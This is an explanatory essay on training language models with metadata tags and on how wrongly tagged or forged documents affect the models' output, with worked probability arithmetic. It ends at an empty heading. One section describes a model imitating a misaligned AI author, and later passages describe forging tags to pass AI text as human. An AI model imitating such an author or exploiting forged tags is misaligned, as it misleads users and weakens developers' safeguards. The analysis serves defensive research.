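# How Wrong Document Tags Affect Language Models Pretrained on Metadata

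## How a language model learns to use document tags

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers pretrain it by running billions or trillions of words from web pages, books and code through the network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next. Most developers use only the text itself, so the model can distinguish an encyclopedia article from an anonymous forum post only by the wording. Some developers also attach a tag to each document, a short piece of text or a special token that gives the document's source, type of author, quality or some other property. A user can then supply a tag to steer the model towards the kind of text that carried it in training.

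Some tags will be wrong because classifiers misjudge sentences, websites repost other people's articles, and people with something to gain may forge tags. The training objective determines how tags influence the model's output, and therefore what effect these errors have.

### Prediction with and without a tag

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write a document x as the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Ordinary pretraining minimises the negative logarithm of that product:

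L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A token the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and a token assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the total loss over all documents, so the model learns to assign high probability to what people wrote.

Conditional training puts a tag c in front of the document, and the model predicts every token given the tag as well as the preceding text:

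L(x | c) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Under this formula, the tag is ordinary text at the start of the document, not an instruction, and the model learns to use it only where it improves prediction. Suppose "my neighbor is" leads to "suing" one time in a thousand across the whole corpus, but one time in fifty in documents from a legal advice forum. When "suing" appears in a forum document, a model that ignores the tag has a loss of 6.9, while one that has learned the connection has a loss of 3.9. Over many documents, this difference moves the parameters towards using the tag. The effect is strongest at the start of a document, because a few paragraphs of legal complaint usually identify the forum without the tag.

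The formula also means that the model learns the distribution of all documents that carry a tag, including those tagged wrongly, because the loss has no term for whether a tag is correct.

Developers differ over whether the model should also learn to predict the tag. The log probability of a tag c and a document x together is log p(c) + log p(x | c). The second term is the conditional loss. Training on the first term teaches the model how common each tag is, which is of little use for writing documents. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found in preliminary experiments that training on the tag tokens slightly lowered scores on later tests, so they left those tokens out of the loss. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, leave them out too, which keeps the loss comparable with that of ordinary pretraining.

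Once training is over, the user writes a tag, then a prompt, and the model samples one token after another given both. At this stage the tag describes no existing document. It works as a request for text of the kind that used to follow it. The request can also be made louder. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* borrows a method from image generation in which the program computes the model's raw score for each candidate token twice, once with the tag (s with tag) and once without it (s without tag), and then stretches the difference:

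s = s without tag + γ · (s with tag − s without tag)

The tag has no effect at γ = 0, its normal effect at γ = 1, and a stronger effect when γ is above 1. The experiments mostly used γ = 1.5.

### Control codes and quality tokens

The idea of tagging a whole training corpus goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters, large for its time, on 140 gigabytes of text, and put a tag called a control code at the start of every training sequence. Most codes were labels that already came with the data, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews, or the name of a section of the discussion site Reddit. For a large collection of web pages, they used each page's full address.

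In the samples, the same prompt produced different text under different codes. Under the code Horror, "A knife" led to a scene with a screaming victim and a weeping spider. Under Reviews, it led to a four-star review saying that the knife does the job well. "My neighbor is" produced a complaint about a jerk under Relationships and a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal. Made-up web addresses also worked, because the model had learned how the parts of an address relate to the text below it. A user could invent one containing a chosen topic or date and get a page to match. Keskar and colleagues could also estimate which part of the training data a passage most resembled by comparing how probable the passage was under each code.

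A document's source can in principle be looked up, but its quality has to be judged, and at the scale of pretraining a machine has to do the judging. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a model that seldom writes offensive text, so they used Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They split the training documents into sentences, scored each one, and put a "bad" token in front of it if its toxicity score exceeded a threshold and a "good" token otherwise. The loss, as written in the paper, includes these tokens, so the model also learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. At inference, they gave the model the good token and let it write.

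The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them for toxicity with the classifier. Samples from the ordinarily trained model averaged 0.0141, while those from the conditionally trained model, given the good token, averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The same classifier had also made the tags, which weakens the measurement and matters for any attempt to estimate how many wrong tags are too many.

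Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores, including filtering, which discards the worst documents. In the toxicity experiment, the model trained on filtered data wrote more toxic text than the conditionally trained one, and its output distribution was further from that of GPT-3, a much larger model used as a yardstick of general ability. Filtering did better on one measure in a different task, following a style guide for computer code. Their explanation for the toxicity result is that a model can learn a good deal from bad text, including grammar and facts, as long as it also gets a signal not to imitate that text later. Models first pretrained without tags, then trained with them only for a final stretch of up to 1.6 billion tokens, remained much more toxic than models trained with tags from the start.

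Tagging has a drawback that filtering does not have in the same form. The offensive sentences stay in the training set, and the model relies on the tag to keep them out of its output. Whenever the classifier labels a toxic sentence as good, that sentence trains the model to write toxic text when given the good token.

### Web addresses and the cooldown

Both of these methods suited research models better than general products, because a model trained only on tagged documents performs worse without a tag, and most users will never type one. Gao and colleagues addressed this problem with a method called MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown. During the first 90% of training, each document is preceded by the domain name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10% is the cooldown, which uses documents without tags and continues with the same learning rate schedule and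 optimiser state.

Without the cooldown, a model trained with tags on every document averaged 50.3 across ten standard tests when it had to work without tags, against 55.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach that average, while the MeCo model used 160 billion, hence the headline claim of a 33% saving in data. Spreading the same proportion of untagged documents, one in ten, throughout training did nearly as well, with an average of 56.4.

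The tag still affected the model after the cooldown. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7 without a tag. It scored 60.9 with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, in front of each question, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The 4chan address lowered scores on all four tests compared, but its 1.1-point effect here was much smaller than the 6.2-point gain from factmonster.com. Addresses that nobody had registered could help too. In a separate test, a Wikipedia address cut the toxicity of the model's free writing several-fold. It also cut the toxicity of a model trained without tags, though by less. This makes sense, because ordinary training text contains many web addresses.

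These numbers come from single training runs, and the data saving has proved harder to repeat than the steering. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports an attempt at MeCo on a different corpus, with a different test suite, in which the model did no better than an ordinary one. In the same study, web addresses did speed up training when untagged documents were included throughout. A model trained this way on 60 billion tokens performed as well as an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Topic labels and quality grades did not speed up training, though topic labels did steer the output well.

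*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) made that contrast between speed and steering clearer by varying how finely a tag divides the corpus. Quality grades on a three-level scale gave no benefit. With the same classifier's grades on a scale at least ten times finer, training on 60 billion tokens again matched training on 100 billion. Very specific topic labels also helped, though less, while a fixed scheme of 576 combinations of topic and format did not.

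A tag with only two values, such as "human" and "AI", is unlikely to make training cheaper, so a developer who adopts one will do so to steer the model. A fine-grained tag does save money, but it divides the corpus among many more values. Each value then has fewer documents, so one wrongly tagged document makes up a larger share of them.

### Tags in current models

Conditional training has also been used on large models. StepFun's technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. StepFun put a readable line of metadata before each example, giving its content type (code, book, paper, web page), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict the metadata along with the text. After that, the metadata stayed in place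 but no longer counted towards the loss. StepFun hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the tags and that further training should focus on the text.

Tags can also help a model answer questions whose answer depends on the country, such as "When does the school year start?" In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with the web address, country and continent in front, and trained matching models on the same articles without them. They then asked each model 1,700 ambiguous questions twice, with a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's preference moved to the right answer both times. Training with tags raised that rate from 6.04% to 7.78% in models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.36% to 24.13% in models with 3 billion.

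The comparison isolates the effect of training with tags, because both models were given the country at test time and only their training differed. However, a larger model that had never trained with location tags did far better than a small one that had. Much of what looks like a learned response to tags may therefore be a general ability to use context, which a model would apply to any plausible heading, true or false.

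### Why wrong tags matter for safety

In the examples so far, a wrong tag leads at worst to a rude sentence or the wrong date for the start of term. A more serious case comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which examines how to safely get very capable work out of a model whose inner workings nobody understands. The paper starts from the hypothesis that a pretrained model is a predictor, which infers from the beginning of a document what sort of world and author would have produced it, and continues accordingly. Somebody who wants a good piece of research can write its title and first lines, and the model will generate what would probably come next.

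The problem with asking a language model for work beyond the ordinary human range is that the model may imitate an AI, since an AI would probably have written such work. Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had to come from a machine. The same shift can happen with research, for two reasons. AI systems write a growing part of the text that models learn from, so any given document is more likely to be theirs. As these systems improve, exceptional quality also becomes evidence of an AI author.

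If that imagined author is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, the model will try to write what such an author would write, which could include a persuasive and subtly harmful answer. This can happen even if the model is not malicious itself and is less capable than the system it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to behave exactly as a malign superintelligence would, and whose advice one should not take either. The model can imitate such a system from the idea of one, even if the training data contains no text by one.

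Early evidence from 2023 that models guess at authorship was slight. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI had written it. But later fine-tuning might have taught the model to say so, and when the byline came at the top of the article, the model filled in a human name. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets and found that frontier models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. A model can therefore get evidence about the author from the prose as well as from an authorship tag, and the two can conflict.

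The argument depends on models being predictors of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and list alternatives, including that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics, in which case an imagined author may explain very little. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI, in the amounts that occur naturally in a training corpus, affects how well aligned the resulting model is. This supports the broader worry that pretraining text shapes how a model behaves. But people write much of that text, and an authorship tag would not distinguish that part from other human writing.

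A tag for author type would combine two of the remedies that Hubinger and colleagues consider. One is to mark every training document with its date and web address, so that a user can ask for a page from a trusted site and the model is less likely to treat the text as coming from somewhere else. The other is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. With an author tag, the AI-written text stays, as the toxic sentences did in the work of Korbak and colleagues, and the user asks for human-written text. This line of research has not established whether tags on known AI text would reveal when a model is imitating another model. Roger Dearnaley's essay *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (2023) makes a related proposal, with tags for conduct such as deceit. The user would set the probability of the deceit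 tag to zero during generation, and could check its original value as a warning sign. That use requires a model that has learned to predict its tags as well as follow them.

All of these schemes assume that the tags are correct. Hubinger and colleagues note that metadata is just another observation, which somebody could have faked or mislabelled, and that a good predictor will account for this. They advise developers to commit to using genuine metadata in training and to make that commitment as visible to the model as they can. They are less worried about false tags at inference. A user who asks for a human-written paper from 2040 is deliberately supplying a false tag, but a model that has learned how its training data was produced should still treat the tag as it did in training.

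Their objection to filtering applies equally to tags. If a single AI-written document slips through the filter, the rule "never predict AI text" no longer fits the training data, and training favors some other rule. Likewise, if a single AI-written document is tagged "human", it is no longer true in the data that the tag always means a human author. The data instead fit the rule that the tag nearly always means a human author, and a model that has learned this rule can still infer that an AI may be the author when the text it must continue seems too good for a human.

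## What counts as a wrong tag, and how to count wrong tags

A tag is wrong when its document lacks the property that the tag states. Two measures of wrong tags can give very different numbers. The flip rate is the share of documents in one true class that carry another class's tag. The contamination share is the share of documents carrying a given tag that are wrongly tagged. Developers who test a classifier on documents of known origin measure flip rates. But the contamination share is what matters for training, because conditional training teaches the model the distribution of all documents that carry the tag.

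### From flip rate to contamination share

Suppose a corpus has two classes, trusted and other, and a fraction π of its documents truly belong to the trusted class. Let a be the share of other documents that carry the trusted tag, and b the share of trusted documents that carry the other tag. Then a fraction π(1 − b) of the corpus carries the trusted tag and deserves it, while a fraction (1 − π)a carries it and does not. Bayes' rule gives

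contamination share = (1 − π)a / [(1 − π)a + π(1 − b)]

In a corpus of a million documents where the trusted class makes up 5% and both flip rates are 1%, 49,500 of the 50,000 trusted documents keep their tag. Of the 950,000 others, 9,500 get the trusted tag by mistake. The tag therefore appears on 59,000 documents, and 16% of them are wrongly tagged. If the trusted class makes up 95% of the corpus instead, a classifier with the same flip rates puts the tag on 940,500 trusted documents and 500 others, a contamination share of about 0.05%.

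The ratio of undeserving to deserving documents shows where the difference comes from:

undeserving / deserving = (1 − π)/π × a/(1 − b)

With a 5% trusted class, the factor (1 − π)/π is 19. To keep contamination to 1%, a developer would need the flip rate among the other documents, a, to be about one in 1,900. Losing trusted documents does much less damage. A stricter classifier that cut a from 1% to 0.1%, but left half of the trusted documents untagged, would lower the contamination share from 16% to 3.7%.

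*Who Wrote This?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to detectors of AI-written text. Among 10,000 essays of which 100 are by AI, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags 495 human essays and 95 AI ones, so only 16% of the flagged essays are by AI. If half of the 10,000 essays are by AI, 95% of the flagged essays are too.

Web addresses are an extreme case because each one covers so little of the corpus. The most common domain in the data that Gao and colleagues used, en.wikipedia.org, accounts for 0.256% of documents. If one in 10,000 of the remaining documents carried that address by mistake, the contamination share would be nearly 4%. But a crawler records the address directly rather than inferring it.

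Experiments often report only a flip rate. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. They varied the share of Spanish stories that their labels missed, which is the flip rate of the Spanish class. The contamination share of the unlabelled pool also depends on how much English the pool holds, so the same flip rate could produce a much larger or smaller contamination share in another corpus.

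### Random, systematic and forged errors

The simplest errors are random, meaning every document has the same chance of getting a wrong tag, whatever its class or wording. Researchers like them because they are easy to make. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced 20% or 60% of the labels in a set of small photographs at random. A software fault that shuffles the tags in one batch could cause random errors in a real corpus, but most real errors have a pattern.

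In class-dependent errors, the chance of a wrong tag depends on the true class, so describing them takes a flip rate for each pair of classes. For example, *ConLID* (2025) found that most of a language's misidentified texts are assigned to fewer than five other languages, usually including one with far more text online. A tag's contamination share combines the flip rates from all the wrong classes, each weighted by how common that class is. A language with far more text can therefore supply most of the documents under a small language's tag, even if its flip rate is low.

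Errors can also depend on the document's content. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran AI detectors on academic texts written by non-native English speakers before ChatGPT's release. Some detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the texts as AI-generated, and others flagged nearly all of them, because detectors that rely on how predictable each word is tend to mistake this style for AI writing. Detectors can also miss AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector Binoculars on a multilingual benchmark and found that it caught only 15% of the AI text in languages other than English.

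An average flip rate hides such patterns. Suppose 2% of AI-written pages are in Danish, and a detector misses half of those pages but none of the others. Its flip rate is then 1% overall but 50% in Danish. Anyone who combines the "human" tag with a Danish prompt is asking for text from the part of the corpus where the tag is least reliable.

Forged tags are deliberate errors, and the forger usually chooses which documents carry them, so even a tiny flip rate is poor evidence of safety. Forgers do not need access to the tags. If a developer tags pages by address, a forger can publish on a trusted site. If a detector assigns the tags, a forger can rewrite the text until it passes. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after software had "humanized" them. People use such software for reasons unrelated to language models,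 but anyone who wanted AI text to be tagged "human" could use it too.

### Cases where the definition decides

Before counting wrong tags, a developer has to decide what the tag means. If a local paper reprints a news agency's story on its website, the paper's web address is correct as a record of where the crawler found the text, but wrong as a record of which newsroom wrote it. The first meaning is safer because a crawler can record where it found a text almost without error. The drawback is that a user who prompts the model with the paper's address will sometimes get text that reads like the agency's.

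A domain that changes owner poses the same problem over time. If a magazine lets its domain lapse and a spammer buys it, every page still carries its true address, but the address now covers two kinds of writing. Adding the crawl date to the tag would separate them. Domains shared by many sites pose a similar problem. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) examined 26.5 million web documents labelled Slovak and found 1.4 million pages from a machine-generated content farm, on subdomains of firebaseapp.com and web.app, two domains of the free hosting service Firebase. The farm barely existed before 2022, yet it supplied 38.7% of one crawl in 2023. Tagging pages with the full host name, rather than only the hosting service, would separate the farm from any legitimate sites there.

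If a person's page quotes a chatbot at length, neither "human" nor "AI" is the right tag for every sentence. A single date can also be wrong for part of a page. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 article displayed beside a box of related stories, one of which reported a missile launch in December 2023. The 2016 date is correct only for the article. Tagging each sentence, as Korbak and colleagues did for toxicity, avoids this problem. A developer who tags whole documents needs a rule for mixed ones, such as using "human" only when a person wrote at least 90% of the words.

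That rule fails when a person and an AI have worked on the same sentences. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the detector Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of them after an AI had lightly edited them. Those flags are wrong if "human" means that a person wrote the first draft. If any AI editing makes a text AI-generated, as Visokay and colleagues define it, the flags are right and the detector was wrong about the other 36%.

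A third tag for mixed authorship would avoid this forced choice, but detectors are less reliable at recognising the mixed class. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detector GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives for the "AI" verdict. The false-positive rate was roughly ten times higher when the study also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted lower confidence.

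The definition of a wrong tag can determine whether most of a tag's documents count as wrongly tagged. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited the pages labelled Yiddish in mC4, a large multilingual web corpus. They traced 42.2% to known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, 21.9% were Hebrew, and the rest were fragments, multilingual pages and small sites. The label's contamination share is at least 21.9% if it means only that a page is in Yiddish, and at least 51.7% if it also means that a person wrote the text in Yiddish.

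### Renamed, coarse and missing tags

A tag can also be odd, vague or absent without being wrong. Gao and colleagues compared several such tags in MeCo, which trains a model first with tags and then without them. Each model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens, and each score is an average over ten tests with no tag in the prompt.

| Tag during training | Example | Average score |
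|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Domain name replaced by a random string | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Suffix only | org | 56.2 |
| Commonest 0.2% of domains, the rest "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org or unknown | 56.4 |
| Commonest 2% of domains, the rest "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org or unknown | 56.3 |

Each result comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run on three different sets of data, the average varied by about 0.1 points. Complete runs would probably vary more, so the gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 points between kinds of tag are suggestive at best. None of the runs used false tags, so the scores measure the benefit of grouping documents but don't measure the harm from grouping them wrongly.

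Random strings worked as well as real domain names because every page from one site still shared a tag that no other site had. If a function h gives each tag c a new name of its own, then

p(x | h(c)) = p(x | c)

because the same documents x stand behind the new name as behind the old one. A complete swap has the same property. If every human document carried the tag "AI" and every AI document the tag "human", the flip rate would be 100%, yet a model could learn both kinds of writing as well as before. For two equally common classes with equal flip rates, the worst flip rate is 50%, at which the tag carries no information about the class.

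Renaming tags as random strings does stop users from steering a model by a tag's ordinary meaning. For example, en.wikipedia.org was never a tag in the training of the model that used random strings. Gao and colleagues invented an address to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com for elementary science, and put it before the questions. This raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2, while the average of a model trained without tags rose only from 55.7 to 55.8. Users can't invent a suitable random string in the same way, because it contains no words from which a model could infer what kind of page follows.

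If every "human" and "AI" tag were swapped, a user who asked for human text would get AI text. A developer who noticed could fix this by swapping the two names at inference. A partial mix-up can't be fixed this way, because each tag is then attached to a mixture of human and AI text. Tags also end up with mixed meanings if a developer renames them halfway through the corpus and reuses the old names for different classes.

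Coarse tags are correct but give little information. The suffix "org" fits both Wikipedia and tvtropes.org, a wiki about storytelling conventions, so a user cannot request just one of them with that tag. Auditors can easily mistake coarseness for error. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to label the language of web text, and 2,043 lines received two different labels. In 1,218 of those lines, both labels were kinds of Arabic. The most common pair was "Modern Standard Arabic" and the general label "Arabic", which can both be correct.

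A missing tag is not a wrong tag, because it gives no information that could be false. In the run that kept only the most common 0.2% of domains, 58% of the text had the tag "unknown", and the model still scored higher than the one trained without tags. Filling in missing tags with a default value can create wrong ones. If a pipeline gives the tag "human" to every page that no detector has flagged, each AI-written page that the detectors missed or never checked gets a wrong tag.

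### Error rates of real labels

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered a model's training data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The first step flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. On a test set, this step flagged 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). If every flagged document were tagged "hazardous", 56% of the documents with that tag would be tagged wrongly (the contamination share), and 2% of the hazardous documents would lack the tag (their flip rate).

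Those figures depend heavily on the test set, in which 36% of the documents were hazardous and many of the others were about general biology. They imply that the list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in that set. On the actual pretraining corpus, it flagged 8.42% of all documents. If 1% of that corpus was hazardous and the list still caught 98% of it, about 12% of the flagged documents would be hazardous, compared with 0.02% of the unflagged ones. A developer who wants to steer towards safe text could then rely on a tag for the unflagged documents, even though the "hazardous" tag would be mostly wrong. Shilov and colleagues quote the 44% as the precision of a classifier, but it is the precision of the word list. O'Brien and colleagues added a trained classifier as a second step to reduce the false alarms.

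Language labels show the effect of rarity in real data. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus in more than a thousand languages, sorted by the automatic language identifier GlotLID. The data for small languages with a large close relative was often heavily contaminated, sometimes with more than 90% of the text coming from the relative. About a third of the 1,900 languages examined had contamination above 10%, measured as the share of documents without any of the language's characteristic words. The developers then filtered the data for those languages further.

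This can happen even with a good identifier. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID averaged a false-positive rate of 0.1% across 76 widely supported languages. At that rate, a language that makes up one page in 10,000 would have a contamination share of about 91%, even if the identifier found every genuine page. Tests on clean text also overstate how well GlotLID works on web text. On a scale where 100 means perfect precision and recall, it scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on lines of web text.

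Slovak, with five million speakers, is tagged much more accurately, although it is close enough to Czech for the two to be confused. Other identifiers disagreed with the Slovak label on 3.12% of the documents that Šuppa and colleagues studied, but these disagreements are only possible errors. Their rules for finding Czech or mixed-language text picked out at most 0.3% of the corpus. In samples of the documents picked out, a native speaker judged about half to be defective for one rule and four-fifths for another.

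Dates are less reliable, at least in search engines. El Lahib and colleagues used Google's date filter to find pages from before a given day, and a language model judged that 33.2% of the 38,879 pages returned contained information from after that day. Some publishers had updated their pages, others displayed newer stories alongside the original, and some pages gave a wrong date. The rate was 46.5% for cutoffs in 2022 and 26.6% for those in 2025, presumably because older pages have had longer to change. These pages came from searches related to forecasting questions, so the rate in a pretraining corpus could be quite different.

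As AI text spreads, the contamination share of the "human" tag rises even if the detector used to assign it stays equally accurate. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. If any AI editing disqualifies a page, a developer who tagged every page in that crawl "human" would have a contamination share of about 24%. With a detector that missed 5% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 3% of human ones, the contamination share would be about 0.7% on the most linked sites and 1.9% on the least linked.

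Estimates like these need a correction for the detector's own mistakes. If it flags a share q of all pages, catches a share r of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true share of AI pages is

(q − f) / (r − f)

Visokay and colleagues estimated f using pages from before 2022 and r using texts of known origin. Their statistical model is more elaborate than this formula and lets the error rates vary with language, site type and text length.

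Another approach uses a model trained on the labels to find the wrong ones, but a model that has memorised its labels reproduces their errors. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which 8% to 58% of the labels were wrong, yet comparing the labels with the model's own predictions gave an estimated error rate of 0 to 6%. Their method instead examines which parameters each example would change during training, and checks whether another label would fit that pattern better. Its estimates were 54% to 96% of the true error rate. The method has worked on image and text classifiers, but it may not work on a language model that learns to write documents under a tag.

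The most direct check is to have people judge a random sample of the documents that carry a tag. This estimates the contamination share without flip rates or base rates, but small samples give imprecise estimates. Šuppa and colleagues included 25 random Slovak documents as a control and found that 8% were defective, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of a tag's documents are wrongly tagged, auditors would have to read about 3,000 of them without finding an error. Even then, they could easily miss a few hundred forged tags among millions of documents.

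## What an ideal learner would do with wrong tags

A developer who has estimated the contamination share can use probability theory to predict how the wrong tags would affect an ideal learner, a model that assigns each document its exact probability of appearing under the tag. Real models only approximate this, but the ideal case shows which effects come from the data rather than from the network and its training.

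### A mixture of right and wrong documents

Write p(x | c) for the distribution of documents that deserve the tag c, q(x) for the distribution of those that carry it wrongly, and η for the contamination share. A random document under the tag comes from the wrong group with probability η and from the right group otherwise, so the documents under the tag follow

p̃(x | c) = (1 − η) · p(x | c) + η · q(x)

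The training loss leads the ideal learner to exactly this mixture. The average loss of a model m over the tagged documents splits into two parts:

average loss = H(p̃) + D(p̃ ‖ m)

H(p̃) is the entropy of the documents. It measures how unpredictable they are, and no model can reduce it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with m instead of p̃. It is never negative, and it is zero only when m equals p̃. A model that had learned only the deserving documents would therefore have a higher loss than one that had learned the mixture.

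Researchers who train image generators on mislabelled pictures start from the same formula. In *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a version with one term for each true class, weighted by the share of pictures with a given label that belong to that class. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) studies generators trained to fool a second network. With ordinary training on noisy labels, such a generator learns the corrupted distribution, so a user who requests one class sometimes gets a picture of another.

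The formula also limits how far the output can move. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event, such as "the text contains an insult". Since p̃ − p = η(q − p),

TV(p̃, p) = η · TV(q, p) ≤ η

If a share η = 0.1% of the documents carrying a tag are wrongly tagged, an ideal learner given that tag will produce any kind of output at most 0.1 percentage points more often than it would if all the tags were correct. The largest increase equals η only if the wrongly tagged documents have nothing in common with the correctly tagged ones.

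Suppose that 2% of documents that deserve the tag contain an insult, and 50% of wrongly tagged ones do. If a share η of the documents under the tag is wrongly tagged, the insult rate under the tag is 2.48% when η is 1% and 2.96% when η is 2%. Each further percentage point of contamination adds another 0.48 points. For any measure of harm that runs from 0 to 1, the average over ordinary samples also rises linearly with η, with a slope of at most one, as long as the kind of documents that are wrongly tagged stays the same.

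A small absolute change can still be a large relative one. If documents that deserve the tag never contain working malware and wrongly tagged ones always do, a contamination share of 0.1% raises the rate from zero to 1 in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 documents then has a 63% chance of including at least one with working malware. The bound also covers only the average over documents sampled with the tag alone. When a prompt follows the tag, the relevant share is the contamination among tagged training documents that begin like the prompt, which can be much higher than η.

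### How far a tag can outweigh the text

When the tag says "human" but the user's text reads like an AI's, the ideal learner uses both as evidence of the document's class and combines them by Bayes' rule. In logarithms, the pieces of evidence add up:

log odds of "human" = log odds before any evidence + weight of the tag + weight of the text

The weight of the tag is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more often the tag appears on human documents than on AI ones. With two classes and the same flip rate ε in both, a human document carries the "human" tag with probability 1 − ε and an AI document carries it with probability ε, so

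weight of the tag = ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the training loss. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The text's weight grows with its length. In *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020), Varshney, Keskar and Socher treat the detection of AI text as a choice between two distributions. On average, each token adds evidence equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If a text favours "AI" by 0.05 nats per token, a predictor of human text has a perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) about 5% higher on that text than a predictor of AI text does. If the two classes are equally common and the text contradicts its tag, an ideal learner considers both classes equally likely once the text's weight equals the tag's.

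| Flip rate | Weight of the tag (nats) | Tokens of contrary text that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 138 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 92 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 44 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When the evidence in the text cancels out the tag, the ideal learner gives both classes even odds. The probability of "human" falls gradually around that point, taking about 88 tokens to go from 90% to 10%. The rate of 0.05 is only an illustration, and real text supplies evidence unevenly. A phrase such as "as a language model" can be enough to identify the class, while a page of dates and prices may add almost no evidence.

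Because the weight is a logarithm, better labelling only slightly increases the amount of contrary text needed to override a tag. Cutting the flip rate by a factor of ten adds only about 2.3 nats, or 46 tokens at this rate. For a tag to outweigh 1,000 tokens of contrary text, the flip rate would have to be about 2 in 10²², far lower than any detector or crawler achieves.

It takes even less contrary text to outweigh a tag for a rare class. In the earlier corpus where the trusted class made up 5% and both flip rates were 1%, the tag adds 4.6 nats of evidence for that class, but the prior odds of 19 to 1 against it subtract 2.9. The remaining 1.7 nats correspond to the 16% contamination share, and 33 tokens of contrary text cancel them. When the flip rates differ, the tag's weight is ln[(1 − b)/a], where a is the flip rate of the other documents and b that of the trusted ones. Leaving half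 of the trusted documents untagged therefore lowers the weight by at most 0.7 nats.

Na and colleagues illustrate the same shift from label to content with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. In their two-class example, 80% of the items with a given label are labeled correctly. While noise hides the content, the optimal prediction mixes the two classes at about 80 to 20. Once the content is clear, the optimal prediction gives nearly all the weight to the class that fits the content, whatever the label.

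A language model can predict a document better by inferring which sources it resembles from the text than by relying on a correct label. For *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues trained language models on eight sources, including court opinions and Reddit comments, with a separate set of parameters for each source. Their smallest model had an average perplexity of 18.4 when it used the parameters for the true source. This fell to 17.8 when it blended all eight sets, weighted by how well each source fitted the text. Some court opinions contain passages about medicine, for example, which a single source label does not show.

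### Tags that are never wrong

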